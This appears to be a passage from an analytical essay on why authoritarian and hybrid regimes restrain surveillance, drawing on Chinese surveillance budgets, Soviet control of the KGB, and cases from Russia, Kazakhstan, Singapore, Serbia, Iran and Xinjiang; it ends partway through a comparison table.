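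The accounts of Hikvision, China's largest video surveillance company, show the same decline. Its controlling shareholder belongs to the state military contractor that built the Xinjiang police platform. Hikvision's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) breaks down its revenue as follows.

| Revenue in billions of yuan | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-services group, China | 15.4 | 13.5 | 12.9 |
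| Main business abroad | 24.0 | 26.0 | 27.2 |
| Newer businesses, such as robots and car sensors | 18.6 | 22.5 | 25.4 |

Hikvision's revenue from public services in China fell by 16 per cent in two years. Some of the decline may reflect lower prices or sales lost to competitors, but Hikvision also lists customers' declining ability to pay among its main risks. Olcott reports that some local governments have paid late or not at all. In 2024 Hikvision withdrew from five contracts in Xinjiang, and a person with direct knowledge of the matter blamed payment problems.

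Lower spending has not made surveillance less capable. New AI cameras can cost up to three times as much as older ones, so some authorities keep their old cameras and replace only the servers that collect the footage. The new servers can analyse video on the spot, which also cuts cloud computing bills. Officials in Yaodu, a town in Sichuan province, budgeted 900,000 yuan for 175 cameras with software that detects abnormal behaviour, or about 5,100 yuan ($760) per camera.

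Tight budgets have therefore changed what local governments buy, but nothing in these purchases suggests that officials decided to watch people less. In 2024 the police minister, Wang Xiaohong, called on forces to upgrade their equipment and use AI to predict crime, and a person familiar with Hikvision's business expects spending to rise quickly.

Some police forces have responded to the shortage by taking money from companies. In *Local Fiscal Constraints and Grassroots Stability* (2025), Greitens describes how police from Shunde, in Guangdong province, travelled almost 1,000 kilometres to Wuhan in April 2023, detained 25 employees of a social media company and forced them to transfer 300 million yuan. Across China, revenue from fines and similar charges rose 14.8 per cent in 2024, while land revenue fell 16 per cent.

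This time the centre did act against the police, saying that standardising how officials treat companies would help the economy. In October 2024 the police ministry limited when officers may freeze funds. In March 2025 the top prosecutors began a campaign against police who cross into other jurisdictions or enforce the law for profit. So business interests can lead the centre to restrain the police, at least when the police are wrongly taking companies' money. But the campaign protects companies' bank accounts and does not limit what the police may watch.

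### Firms that gain from surveillance

Many firms profit from surveillance. Olcott reports that the company supplying Hikvision's AI chips has grown rapidly with the upgrades. According to the Wall Street Journal, the two firms behind Green Dam had ties to the police ministry and the army, and the government had paid for a year's use of the program. Police contracts can also help a firm sell to other customers. Research by the economist David Yang and colleagues, described in Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage*, found that firms with contracts in police districts with many cameras went on to produce more commercial software.

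Firms that do not sell to the police may still want lighter rules for themselves. Between 2023 and 2025, changes to the facial recognition measures and the export provisions let firms collect or move data more freely, but neither change limited the police. Commercial pressure did favor restraint in the case of Green Dam, because the order would have cost manufacturers money and lost them goodwill without bringing them any sales. Commercial pressure is therefore most likely to produce restraint when a regime forces unwilling firms to carry out surveillance, and least likely when it pays them to do so.

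Weak demand at home does not make suppliers oppose surveillance either. Hikvision's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) records that, for the first time, its overseas and newer businesses together earned more than its three domestic groups, and that it was expanding its security business abroad more actively. If Chinese police forces cannot pay, the company has more reason to look for customers abroad.

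## Elite interests: control of local officials and fear of the security services

Customers, exporters and angry citizens put outside pressure on leaders, but leaders may also limit surveillance for their own reasons. To keep control, the centre restricts what local officials do with surveillance, because those officials misuse it, hide information or provoke unrest. To protect themselves, leaders also restrict the security services, which could target them.

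A leadership that wants to control local officials can take surveillance tools away from counties and cities while watching everyone more closely itself. Fear of the security services should instead lead it to limit the most powerful agencies in the capital, which public anger and commercial pressure have hardly constrained.

### Why the centre distrusts its own officials

The control motive comes from what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal gives an agent a job, but the two want different things and the principal cannot see everything the agent does. In Henan, for example, Zhengzhou officials used a disease-control tool to stop bank depositors from protesting, which caused a national scandal.

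Surveillance data have the same problem. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how Beijing judges local officials by stability targets, which gives them strong reasons to prevent petitions and protests and to manipulate the figures. Officials may suppress alerts when leaders demand stability and inflate them when leaders demand vigilance. Suppose a county's software normally flags forty people a month as likely protesters. A party secretary hoping for promotion might report only five of them, then lower the threshold during a security campaign until the software flags ninety. Beijing would get precise-looking figures both times but learn little about the county.

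Agents may also know more than their superiors about how dangerous a protest is. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) notes that some officials can tell which protests their usual tactics cannot control, and that this gives them room to defy orders. A police chief who does not want to use violence against neighbours can report that the crowd was too large to control, and a distant minister will find it hard to prove otherwise.

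Soviet leaders had trouble controlling even shop directors. *A Force That Eluded Control* (2010), a study of Moscow's trade organisations, describes how directors decided whether food was fit to sell. The grading standards were so vague that an expert misjudged some herring when investigators tested him. A director could therefore cheat and still appear to be acting in good faith.

### A direct view from Beijing

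Cameras can give the central government information without relying on local officials. Weber describes data-sharing systems that cover the regions around Beijing (about 109 million people) and Shanghai (174 million), together about a fifth of China's population. Information from Tibet still passes through layers of officials before it reaches the capital, but the party plans a national command centre.

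A national surveillance system can create political problems for China's leaders. Security agencies have long tolerated complaints about local officials because these draw blame away from the central government. Weber suggests that once Beijing has a national system, people may ask why it still ignores their grievances. The system would also make it harder for Beijing to present itself as the public's guardian, the role that Jia thinks its privacy laws serve, because leaders who can watch a county live cannot claim not to know what happens there. Beijing therefore has some reason to limit what it sees, or to keep quiet about how much it sees. So far this seems to be only a possible cause of restraint, because the plan for the national centre is still in place.

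A single policy can take powers from subordinates and send their data upwards. Anastasopoulos and Lian observe that after a backlash, Beijing tends to issue new guidance and centralise authority. China's rules on algorithms similarly limit platforms' freedom while giving the regulator information about how their systems work. Since March 2022 large platforms have had to register any recommendation system that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Major changes to such a system can trigger a security review.

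Beijing could forbid a county to use face recognition on residents who travel to the capital to complain about the county, and also connect the county's cameras to a national platform. This would make the petitioners safer from the county's party secretary but put dissidents whom Beijing wants to find in more danger.

If the motive is to control local officials, local powers should shrink while more data flow to the central government. The State Council's 2025 data-sharing rules fit this pattern, but the end of the health codes fits it less well. A leadership that cared mainly about control would probably have kept its own travel card and taken over the cities' platforms.

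### Guards who can overthrow the ruler

Rulers need security services to protect them from their enemies, but they fear these services because those strong enough to protect a ruler are also strong enough to overthrow one. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. President Milton Obote of Uganda, for example, came to fear General Idi Amin and demoted him, but Amin overthrew Obote in 1971. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites figures showing that coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

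McMahon and Slantchev model the dilemma as a game between a ruler and a general. The ruler picks a general from one of several social groups, some more privileged than others, and gives him military resources. The general then decides whether to attempt a coup. Afterwards, whoever holds power has to defeat a foreign army or a domestic uprising. In the model, the strength of the ruler's own guard is fixed, and every general would seize power if success were certain.

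A coup pays only if the general can also survive what comes next. Let F be his strength (his competence multiplied by his resources), measured against a ruler's guard of strength 1, and let T be the size of the outside threat. His coup succeeds with probability F/(F + 1), and he defeats the threat with probability F/(F + T). Ruling is worth 1 to him, his position under the present ruler is worth b, and attempting a coup costs him c. He stays loyal when

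b × F/(F + T) ≥ F/(F + 1) × F/(F + T) − c

Suppose F is 4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.2, so a coup would succeed four times in five. Against a small threat, with T equal to 1, he would also win the later fight four times in five. A coup is then worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.44 and loyalty is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, so he rebels. If T is 4, he has only an even chance of winning the later fight. A coup is then worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.20 and loyalty is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so he stays loyal.

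In the model, no coups occur when the ruler and the general both know the size of the threat. The ruler can always limit the general's resources enough to keep him loyal, though this sometimes leaves the army too weak to deal with the threat. Coups become possible when only the general knows how large the threat is. A ruler who expects a large threat funds the army well, and if the threat turns out to be small, the general is strong enough to rebel and has reason to. If the ruler instead expects a small threat, he is safe from the general but badly exposed if the threat turns out to be large.

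McMahon and Slantchev's model is about armies and applies only loosely to surveillance. A secret police force has less firepower than an army, but it probably shares the advantage that makes the general dangerous, which is knowing more than the ruler about who is plotting. In the model, the dilemma weakens as the ruler's estimate of the threat approaches the general's. A ruler who fears the police therefore has good reason to want another source of information, such as a camera feed sent straight to the capital. Fear of the police would then lead to more surveillance, run by someone else.

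McMahon and Slantchev argue that a ruler who fears his own guards gets more protection for the money by hiring a competent general and giving him fewer resources than by hiring an incompetent one. If the same holds for surveillance, leaders would buy the best software available and limit who can use it.

*Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski 2018) models the secret police more directly. A ruler relies on security agents to stop opponents from organising, and the agents can exploit this reliance in two ways. One is what Dragu and Przeworski call politics, where the agents use their influence to gain at the ruler's expense, as when a security chief pressures the ruler into giving him a ministry. The other is corruption, where they enrich themselves without reducing what the ruler gets from power, as when a police chief takes bribes from smugglers.

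In the model, the ruler is more likely to survive when the agents can engage only in politics than when they can also be corrupt, and both the ruler and the agents are better off. Dragu and Przeworski conclude that opportunities for corruption distort the agents' incentives to prevent threats.

A ruler may have a selfish reason to stop police officers from selling surveillance data or using it for extortion. China's 2025 campaign against police who enforce the law for profit is consistent with this, though the official reason was to help the economy. Such limits protect people from crooked officers but could make the police better at repression. Dragu and Gieczewski's *Strength in Numbers* (2024) shows with a model that when security services are corrupt, higher spending on them can accompany a weaker ability to repress. Falling sales of police cameras in China therefore don't necessarily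 mean that its police are getting weaker.

### The Soviet Union after Beria

After Stalin's death in March 1953, Soviet leaders restrained a security service because they were afraid of it. Lavrentiy Beria headed the interior ministry, which included the secret police, and had used its officers to gather compromising material on other Communist Party members. His colleagues feared that he would turn the ministry against them, so they conspired against him that summer and had him executed in December.

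The historian Robert Hornsby writes in History Today that the leaders then split the ministry so that no later security chief could threaten them in the same way. One part kept ordinary policing, and the other became the KGB, the Soviet security service, in 1954. The KGB was formally a committee instead of a full ministry, and the leadership cut its staff, salaries and pensions. Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, called the KGB the party's eyes and ears, and threatened to pluck out the eyes and rip off the ears if it ever turned on the party.

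Some of the limits also helped ordinary people. The leadership banned torture in investigations, allowed only courts to convict people and let prosecutors review KGB cases, though Hornsby finds that these rules were flexible in practice.

The party also limited whom the KGB could recruit. *Soviets Prohibited KGB from Recruiting Deputies, Judges and Prosecutors* (Goble, 2019) reports the Russian researcher Boris Lvin's findings from a 1983 instruction in the KGB archives in Latvia. The instruction barred the KGB from using as agents anyone elected to a party committee, senior party staff, members of councils and legislatures at any level, trade union officials, judges or prosecutors. Officers of the rank of colonel or above also appear to have been off limits.

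The recruitment ban protected officials. An informer on a party committee would have been an excellent source on what its members said in private. According to Lvin, the KGB regarded its recruits as second-class people who could be kept in line only with compromising material. Recruiting a party secretary would have given a KGB officer power over a party boss.

But the ban did not stop the KGB from watching officials. It covered recruitment and other secret work for the KGB, so officers could still follow a party secretary or collect stories about one from other people. According to *A Force That Eluded Control*, Yuri Andropov, as head of the KGB under Leonid Brezhnev, gathered a large amount of evidence of low moral standards among the nomenklatura, the officials who held the important posts in the Soviet system. Andropov succeeded Brezhnev as Soviet leader in 1982, nearly thirty years after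 Beria's execution, but he came to power through the party, without a coup.

The length of the list also makes fear a less convincing explanation. Lvin was surprised that it covered trade union officials and members of the lowest councils, since national leaders had little reason to worry about the KGB blackmailing a village councillor. He thinks the protection of union officials reflected the Soviet state's ideological image of itself. The rule was also in an internal instruction, so the leadership could have changed it without the public knowing.

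Supervising the KGB brought its own dangers. An account published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), with data from 1989, suggests that the party may have been reluctant to let its own legal department make the most important decisions about KGB staff and policy. A few Central Committee secretaries probably made them instead. The job of supervising the KGB was highly coveted because it gave its holder political power, and so an advantage over colleagues.

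Surveillance of ordinary citizens continued and in some ways deepened. Hornsby describes KGB officers reading private mail, planting listening devices and breaking into flats more than ever before, while violence declined. They followed almost 6,750 people in 1967, according to one leaked report. That year the KGB also gave nearly 12,400 people warnings or public reprimands, while courts jailed just under 100 for anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda. The leaders' fear of the police had helped produce a force that was less brutal but effective at managing the population.

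### Rival agencies in China

China's leaders protect themselves partly by keeping several security agencies in competition. Weber takes this point from Minxin Pei, who also describes a network of millions of informers and spies, many unpaid. Pei thinks they have done more than cameras or AI to suppress dissent. The system needs so many people partly because the party maintains several agencies.

This arrangement limits each agency but doesn't reduce surveillance as a whole, and may increase it, because several agencies can watch the same dissident. A senior politician is probably safer, since an agency plotting against the leadership would risk being discovered by the others.

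Pooling data could undermine this protection. An agency that can search only its own files has to ask its rivals for the rest, and they will notice what it is looking for. If one national platform held everything, the people running it could see far more than any single agency does now. Leaders who worried about this could split access among several agencies, log every search or leave their own data out.

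China's published rules contain little that protects leaders from their own police. The camera regulation limits cameras near secret state organs, but this protects offices more clearly than it protects leaders. Didi's trip records probably included officials' journeys, which may have worried the leadership, but the regulator cited national security more broadly.

### Why a ruler might accept limits

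A ruler's colleagues would have little reason to believe a promise not to spy on them. The economist Roger Myerson analysed the general problem in a 2008 article, *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*. A leader competing for power needs supporters and offers to reward them after victory. Once in power, the leader can save money by cheating them. Supporters who foresee this will not fight for the leader, so a leader who answers to nobody cannot raise a strong enough force.

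Myerson's solution is a court or council where the supporters meet. If the leader cheats one of them, the others find out and can withdraw their support together. A leader accepts this because people will believe a leader's promises only if the leader could lose power by breaking them.

In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (2013), Carles Boix and Milan Svolik argue that a dictator's allies in an established dictatorship cannot easily tell whether they are getting their agreed share of power, because dictators govern largely in secret. Parties, legislatures and advisory councils give allies regular information, which makes mistaken rebellions less likely. But these institutions constrain a dictator only while the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. Once the dictator is much stronger than they are, the institutions stop working or collapse.

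Both theories suggest why surveillance matters inside a ruling group, though neither is about surveillance. Allies can threaten a leader only if they can talk privately, and a leader who hears all their conversations can break up a plot before a second person joins it. Allies should therefore want strict limits on surveillance of themselves. A ruler who still needs them may agree, but has much less reason to keep the agreement once strong enough to rule without them.

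A ruler's promise not to wiretap colleagues is also unusually hard to check. McMahon and Slantchev question theories in which coups happen because an army cannot tell whether the ruler has kept a bargain. They point out that soldiers can see their budget and usually help write it. This objection is much weaker for wiretaps, because a minister cannot easily find out whether anyone is listening. Colleagues should therefore put more trust in limits they can see, such as splitting a ministry or giving a rival control of the files.

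### What would show the motive

Documents seldom record why leaders restrained surveillance. Researchers can read the KGB's files in Latvia because the Soviet Union collapsed, but the Chinese Communist Party still controls its own archives. Writers on China therefore often infer that leaders wanted a rule because they gained from it. This is weak evidence, because one outcome can serve several purposes. The punishments in Zhengzhou disciplined local officials and also made the authorities look like the people's protectors, so they fit Jia's account of popular legitimation just as well.

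The details of a restraint can help show the motive behind it. Leaders who want popularity have to publicise what they do. Those who want control over local officials can be expected to punish them for hiding information, even without a public scandal, and to make sure the data reach the central authorities. Leaders who fear their own police can keep the rules secret, exempt people by rank and act soon after a scare among top leaders.

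The breakup of Beria's ministry fits the fear motive very well, because his colleagues acted within months of Stalin's death and targeted the agency that threatened them. In China, the evidence for the control motive is stronger than the evidence for fear. The 2025 data-sharing rules, for example, help the central government see what local governments know, and no public outcry seems to have prompted them. The evidence that Chinese leaders are protecting themselves comes mainly from Pei's account of rival agencies, and having rival agencies also gives leaders better information.

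Internal records could reveal more. The minutes of the meeting where officials adopted a limit might show what they feared. An internal instruction might require the police to get the party's approval before tapping the phone of anyone above a certain rank. Technical records could also help, such as a list of faces or number plates that the software must ignore, or a log of who searched for whom.

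A Cold War document offers limited evidence that leaders feared their own security services. In a resolution of April 1965, the Politburo of the Bulgarian Communist Party (1965) authorised the government to take all necessary steps to stop foreign intelligence services from tapping party officials' phones. Leaders had evidently discussed their own exposure to surveillance and acted on it. But the resolution was directed at foreign spies, and a similar order against Bulgaria's own security service would be much better evidence.

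## Testing the explanations on other regimes and on cases without restraint

Public anger, commercial interest and elite interest can each account for part of what China did. But the Chinese cases all come from one ruling party, so they are poor evidence of which matters most. Since 2019, at least five other governments have stopped, narrowed or withdrawn surveillance measures after objections. The authorities carried on in Xinjiang and in the Moscow metro. If one of the three causes generally drives restraint, it should be strong where governments gave way and weak where they did not.

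Russia, Kazakhstan and Iran are authoritarian. They hold elections, but voters cannot use them to remove the people with the most power. Singapore and Serbia are hybrid regimes, where opposition parties compete and win seats but the ruling party has large built-in advantages. A hybrid government can lose votes over an unpopular measure, so its restraint is less surprising and is weaker evidence about autocracies.

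### Russia's vaccine codes

In 2021 many Russian regions required people entering restaurants, theatres and shopping centres to show a QR code confirming that they had been vaccinated against Covid or had recovered from it. On 12 November the cabinet sent two bills to the State Duma, the lower house of parliament. One would have introduced the codes nationwide for public places, and the other would have required them on planes and long-distance trains. The rules could have taken effect on 1 February 2022.

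The codes were unpopular. The Moscow Times' *Three Quarters of Russians Against Kremlin Plan for Vaccine Passports* (2021) reports a survey of 1,603 people by the Levada Center, an independent pollster. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2022) puts opposition at about 67 per cent and describes mass protests nationwide in late 2021. Kazan, the capital of Tatarstan, began requiring codes on public transport that November. The Moscow Times (2021) reported that police detained at least five people there and that several bus conductors were in hospital after attackers beat and pepper-sprayed them.

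*The ‘nurses’ vs. the ‘economists’* (2021), from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, describes a split in the cabinet over the codes. The ministers in charge of health wanted them because they hoped to speed up vaccination, while the economic ministers feared the damage to business. Each official had to report to President Vladimir Putin on different targets. Putin's staff worried that the restrictions were lowering his ratings and could set off protests.

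Businesses added to the pressure. Meduza's *QR codes?* (2021) reports that airlines gave the first deputy prime minister, Andrey Belousov, estimates of what they would lose. Nobody had settled who would check codes at railway stations, or whether people seeing off a relative would need one. A source close to the government expected the carriers to ask for subsidies.

On 24 November the Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, used the messaging app Telegram to invite comments on the codes and received about 700,000, most of them hostile. A source close to Volodin told Meduza that the speaker had opposed the codes from the start and invited comments to show that the public did too. The Bell's *Coronavirus restrictions divide Russian political elite* also describes the invitation as a way to highlight discontent. Public anger therefore affected the outcome, but partly because a powerful politician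 found it useful.

The Duma's leadership dropped the transport bill on 13 December. *Duma Council scraps controversial bill on QR codes for air, train passengers*, from the state news agency TASS, attributes the decision to the opinions of the regions and messages from the public. The reference to the regions is odd, because three quarters of them had approved the proposal. Meduza's sources said Putin made the decision. The public-places bill passed its first reading on 16 December, but the Duma's leadership unanimously withdrew it on 17 January 2022, according to Meduza's *Canceling QR-codes* (2022). Russia was entering another wave of infections at the time, so the health argument for the codes still applied.

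This restraint was modest, because it stopped the cabinet from requiring the codes nationwide but let regional governors keep their own rules. The Moscow Times' *Russia Delays Legislation on Coronavirus Health Passes* (2022) notes that most regions already required codes in shopping centres, restaurants and cultural venues. The regions dropped these rules as the pandemic faded, and the government has had little reason to revive the bills since.

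Putin had deliberately left such decisions to the governors. *How Putin Quashed Internal Power Struggle over Botched Pandemic Response*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that this directed public anger at the governors. Meduza's sources said that Putin's political staff objected less to the public-places bill because the governors would choose which places needed codes. Having a subordinate to blame can therefore make surveillance easier to impose as well as to abandon.

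After a scandal in 2021, the government also wanted to change the public-places bill so that soldiers and security officers could get their codes without making their personal data more widely available. This is the kind of exemption for insiders that would show elites protecting themselves, but the government most likely feared leaks, and there is no sign that this fear contributed to the bill's failure.

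### Kazakhstan's interception certificate

Most websites encrypt what they exchange with a visitor, so a phone company can see which site someone is using but not what they read or write there. The browser confirms that it has reached the real site by checking that a trusted organisation has signed the site's certificate, a kind of digital identity card. If users install a certificate that the state controls, the state can pose as any website, decrypt the traffic, read it and pass it on to the real site.

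In July 2019, mobile operators in Kazakhstan's capital, then called Nur-Sultan, told customers to install a "national security certificate". The country had first announced a similar scheme in late 2015 and then let it lapse. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that someone was intercepting connections to a few dozen sites, including Facebook, Google and Twitter. Several Kazakh lawyers sued the operators.

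The interception stopped in early August, after about three weeks. The National Security Committee, the country's main security agency, called it a completed test and said people could remove the certificate. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, who had taken office that year, claimed to have ordered the test and said there was no reason for concern. On 21 August, Google and Mozilla announced that their browsers would reject the certificate even if a user had installed it, and Apple did the same.

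In December 2020, a few weeks before a parliamentary election, operators in the capital again told customers to install a certificate, this time as part of a cybersecurity exercise. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft blocked it within two weeks. No permanent scheme is publicly known to have followed, but the government has shown it is willing to try again.

Only the 2019 retreat clearly counts as restraint, because the browsers had not yet blocked the certificate and the state could have continued. Once they blocked it, the state lost much of its ability to intercept traffic this way. Browser makers risked little by blocking it, because Kazakhstan had only about 19 million people. Foreign firms with large sales in China have more to lose there, and Chinese users can switch to domestic browsers.

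Evidence that elite interests played a role is harder to find. Tokayev later fell out with the head of the National Security Committee, Karim Massimov, whom the authorities arrested for treason during the unrest of January 2022. But there is no public evidence that Tokayev ended the 2019 interception because he feared the agency.

### Singapore's limits on contact-tracing data

Singapore's ruling party has governed since 1959 and won 83 of the 93 elected seats in parliament in 2020. During the pandemic the government ran TraceTogether, an app and a wearable token that recorded nearby devices. A separate system, SafeEntry, logged visits to shops and offices.

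Ministers promised that the government would use TraceTogether data only to trace infections. In January 2021 it emerged that the police could also demand the data for criminal investigations, and had already done so in a murder case. The opposition Workers' Party (2021) argued that the government could have avoided the "furore" by being clear from the start. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, had told parliament that he forgot about the Criminal Procedure Code when he made the promise, and that he had sleepless nights afterwards. In his speech *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether*, the leader of the opposition, Singh (2021), traces the error to section 20 of that code, which gives the police a general power to demand documents and other evidence.

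The government responded within a month by introducing a bill on 1 February under a certificate of urgency, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021). Parliament passed it the next day. The law limits all government agencies, including the police, to using the data for contact tracing or for investigating seven categories of serious crime, such as murder, rape and drug trafficking. Smart Nation Singapore's *Key Legislative Amendments in COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* says the law covers personal data from TraceTogether, SafeEntry and BluePass, another contact-tracing system, but not anonymised data. The government would have to return to parliament to add more uses, according to the South China Morning Post.

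Bloomberg's *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021) describes the law as formalising police access, which is fair if the law is compared with what ministers had promised. Compared with the powers the police already had, though, the law was a restraint. A detective investigating a burglary could have demanded the data in January but not after the law took effect.

The public had unusual leverage because contact tracing needed their cooperation, and people could leave the token at home or switch off the app's Bluetooth. The data were also of limited use against political opponents, since the system recorded who had been near whom but not what they said. The government wound down both systems in February 2023 and said it had deleted the data, except for records from the murder case.

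### Serbia's police bills

In 2019 Serbia's interior ministry began installing cameras from the Chinese company Huawei in Belgrade, with about a thousand planned. The national data protection commissioner rejected the ministry's privacy impact assessment. In 2021 the ministry drafted a law on internal affairs that would have given the police a legal basis for automated face recognition in public places.

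The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, led the campaign against the bill, with support from European groups and some members of the European Parliament. The interior minister, Aleksandar Vulin, withdrew the bill on 23 September 2021, about six months before a general election. The ministry published a new version in December 2022, and the government withdrew it the same month.

The campaigners had outside help that Russian protesters lacked. Serbia has been a candidate to join the European Union since 2012 and would eventually have to meet EU data protection standards, so its government had something to lose by ignoring European critics. It is uncertain how much this mattered, because the coming election and public criticism at home also gave the government reason to retreat.

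The withdrawals removed no cameras, did not ban face recognition, and left the ministry free to write a third bill. Other surveillance continued. In December 2024 Amnesty International reported that Serbian police and intelligence officers had used phone-unlocking equipment and spyware against journalists and activists. This fits a warning by Carrozza and colleagues that AI surveillance does more to help than to constrain governments that are becoming more authoritarian. China built its surveillance system over decades on top of a dense network of officials and informers, but a government without such a network can now buy the main components ready-made.

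### Iran's paused hijab law

Iran elects a president and a parliament, but unelected clerics decide who may stand and can block new laws. In September 2022 Mahsa Amini, a young woman arrested over Iran's compulsory dress code, died in police custody, and mass protests followed. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how the regime responded with street cameras that use AI to detect women without the required coverings.

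Iran's parliament passed a new hijab and chastity law in September 2023. The law set heavy fines and other penalties for breaking the dress code, required businesses to help enforce it, and told the police to build systems that identify offenders through fixed and mobile cameras. It was due to take effect in December 2024, but more than 300 Iranian activists, writers and journalists signed a petition against it. President Masoud Pezeshkian, who had criticised harsh enforcement while campaigning for election, called the law ambiguous. The Supreme National Security Council then told parliament not to bring it into force.

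The leadership had good reason to fear unrest. Many women were already ignoring the dress code, the economy was weak, and Iran's ally Bashar al-Assad had fallen from power in Syria a few days before the law was due to take effect. Public anger and elite interest are hard to separate here because the elite feared the public.

The pause applied only to the new law, so older laws still required the hijab, and the cameras stayed in use. In March 2025 a United Nations fact-finding mission described drones that watched for women without a hijab, a phone app for reporting them to the police, and face recognition at the entrance to a Tehran university. Anastasopoulos and Lian judge that even before the uprising of January 2026, the technology was failing to stop defiance of the hijab rules. The pause has no fixed end, so the council could lift it with a single decision.

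Iran's government gave up the least surveillance of the five. It dropped a new law whose penalties were public but kept the cameras, which it had always been able to use without that law.

### Moscow's metro cameras

Moscow began adding live face recognition to its street cameras in 2017 and installed cameras with it in the metro in 2018. By 1 September 2020 all of the city's roughly 175,000 cameras had it, and by 2022 there were more than 220,000, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). The case began on 23 August 2019, when Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist, which held a banner about the prison sentence the activist faced for peaceful protest.

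Police monitoring the internet found photographs of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel. The pictures did not name him, but the police identified him in less than two days. They arrested him at a metro station on 30 August and, according to Glukhin, said that the face recognition cameras had identified him. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283) for failing to notify the authorities of the protest.

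The government did not tell the European court whether it had used face recognition. Russian law did not require the police to record when they used it, so Glukhin could not prove it directly. The judges accepted that the police had used it, partly because nobody offered another explanation for such a quick identification. On 4 July 2023 they ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and to freedom of expression. They also noted that Russian law allowed the police to process biometric data for any offence, however minor.

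The judgment did not ban face recognition, so even a government that obeyed it in full could have kept its cameras. The court said it was deciding only whether the police could justify using the technology on Glukhin, and it called for detailed rules and strong safeguards. In the legal commentary *Glukhin v. Russia*, Cocito (2024) also interprets the judgment as finding face recognition highly intrusive but not incompatible with fundamental rights.

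Russia did not comply with the judgment. It had ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, although the court could still rule on earlier events. The court awarded Glukhin €16,200 in damages and legal costs, due by 4 January 2024. In October 2025 the Council of Europe, which supervises whether states carry out the court's judgments, still listed the case as awaiting payment information. In a letter to Russia's foreign minister that December, the Council of Europe (2025) found no sign that Russia had done anything to carry out the court's judgments since 2022.

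Meanwhile the police had started detaining people before they could protest. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *OVD-Info* (2022) cites the rights group OVD-Info, which counted at least 37 people detained in the metro with the help of face recognition on 9 May 2022, when Russia marks the Soviet victory in World War II. Police held only five of them over that day's protests. On Russia Day, 12 June, the police detained 43 more, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe. The International Press Institute's *Two journalists detained in Moscow Metro using facial recognition software* reports that one of them, the journalist Asya Kazantseva, said officers had explained that people with earlier administrative offences should not enter the metro on the holiday.

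Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters* reports that OVD-Info counted 141 such preventive detentions in 2022. Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro, and officers had indicated to 28 of them that facial recognition had identified them. The technology works well for this because the police already have photographs of the people they want and metro passengers pass by cameras. Anastasopoulos and Lian think AI is much more reliable at confirming a known suspect's identity than at finding unknown opponents in a population.

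Some people in Russia did object to the cameras. In February 2020, police detained activists who had gathered outside the presidential administration with their faces painted to confuse the cameras, RFE/RL reported. By the end of 2022, OVD-Info had helped detainees file 18 lawsuits in Russian courts against the system and the detentions. But there were few objectors, and the police were free to arrest them.

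The use of face recognition has since spread to other groups. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025) describes a 19-year-old whom police detained in the metro while he was appealing against his call-up. About 20 other young men were reportedly being held at the same conscription centre in similar circumstances. Radio Azattyk's *В МВД России отчитались о задержании в московском метро 140 мигрантов* reports that Russia's interior ministry said it had detained about 140 migrants in the metro using the "newest technology", which may mean face recognition but could cover other tools.

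The same president ruled in both cases, so a difference in leader cannot explain why the metro cameras and the vaccine codes had different outcomes. The vaccine codes would have made millions of people stop at a door and show a phone. The metro cameras scan millions of people too, but most passengers never notice, and only those on a police list face consequences. The cameras also helped the police find opponents, which the vaccine codes were never designed to do.

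### Xinjiang

Nobody has yet forced a comparable retreat in Xinjiang. In June 2026 Carrozza and colleagues still described the digital monitoring there as comprehensive, with biometric data and automated risk scores.

The people under the heaviest surveillance have little power to resist it. The region's Turkic Muslims make up less than 1 per cent of China's population, and complaining publicly can lead to detention. People elsewhere in China do not face the same checkpoints, and because of censorship they get little independent news about the region. The health codes, by contrast, inconvenienced people in Shanghai and Beijing as well as in Urumqi.

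Foreign pressure over Xinjiang has been strong. In October 2019 the United States restricted exports to Hikvision and other Chinese firms because of their role there. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in the region might amount to crimes against humanity. These steps raised costs for some firms, but those firms also had the Chinese state as a customer. Hikvision did later withdraw from contracts in the region, but reportedly because of payment problems.

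Beijing also cannot easily blame subordinates, because it has publicly defended the campaign as counter-terrorism. Admitting that the surveillance went too far would mean criticising the top leadership, which is much harder than disciplining a few officials in Zhengzhou.

### What the cases have in common

| Case and regime | Who was bound | Public pressure | Commercial pressure | Elite pressure | Outcome | Later reversal |
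|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, vaccine codes (authoritarian) | The cabinet, but not the governors | Strong | Moderate: airlines and economic ministers | Strong: Duma speaker and Putin's staff | Both bills withdrawn, 2021–22 | None known |
| Kazakhstan, certificate (authoritarian) | Security agency and phone operators | Moderate | Strong, but mostly after the first retreat | None known | Interception stopped, August 2019 | Tried again in December 2020 |
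| Singapore, contact tracing (hybrid) | All government agencies | Strong | None visible | Moderate: ministers had broken a promise | Police use limited by law, 2021 | None; system closed in 2023 |
| Serbia, police bills (hybrid) | Interior ministry | Moderate | Weak | None known | Bill withdrawn, 2021 | New bill in 2022, also withdrawn |
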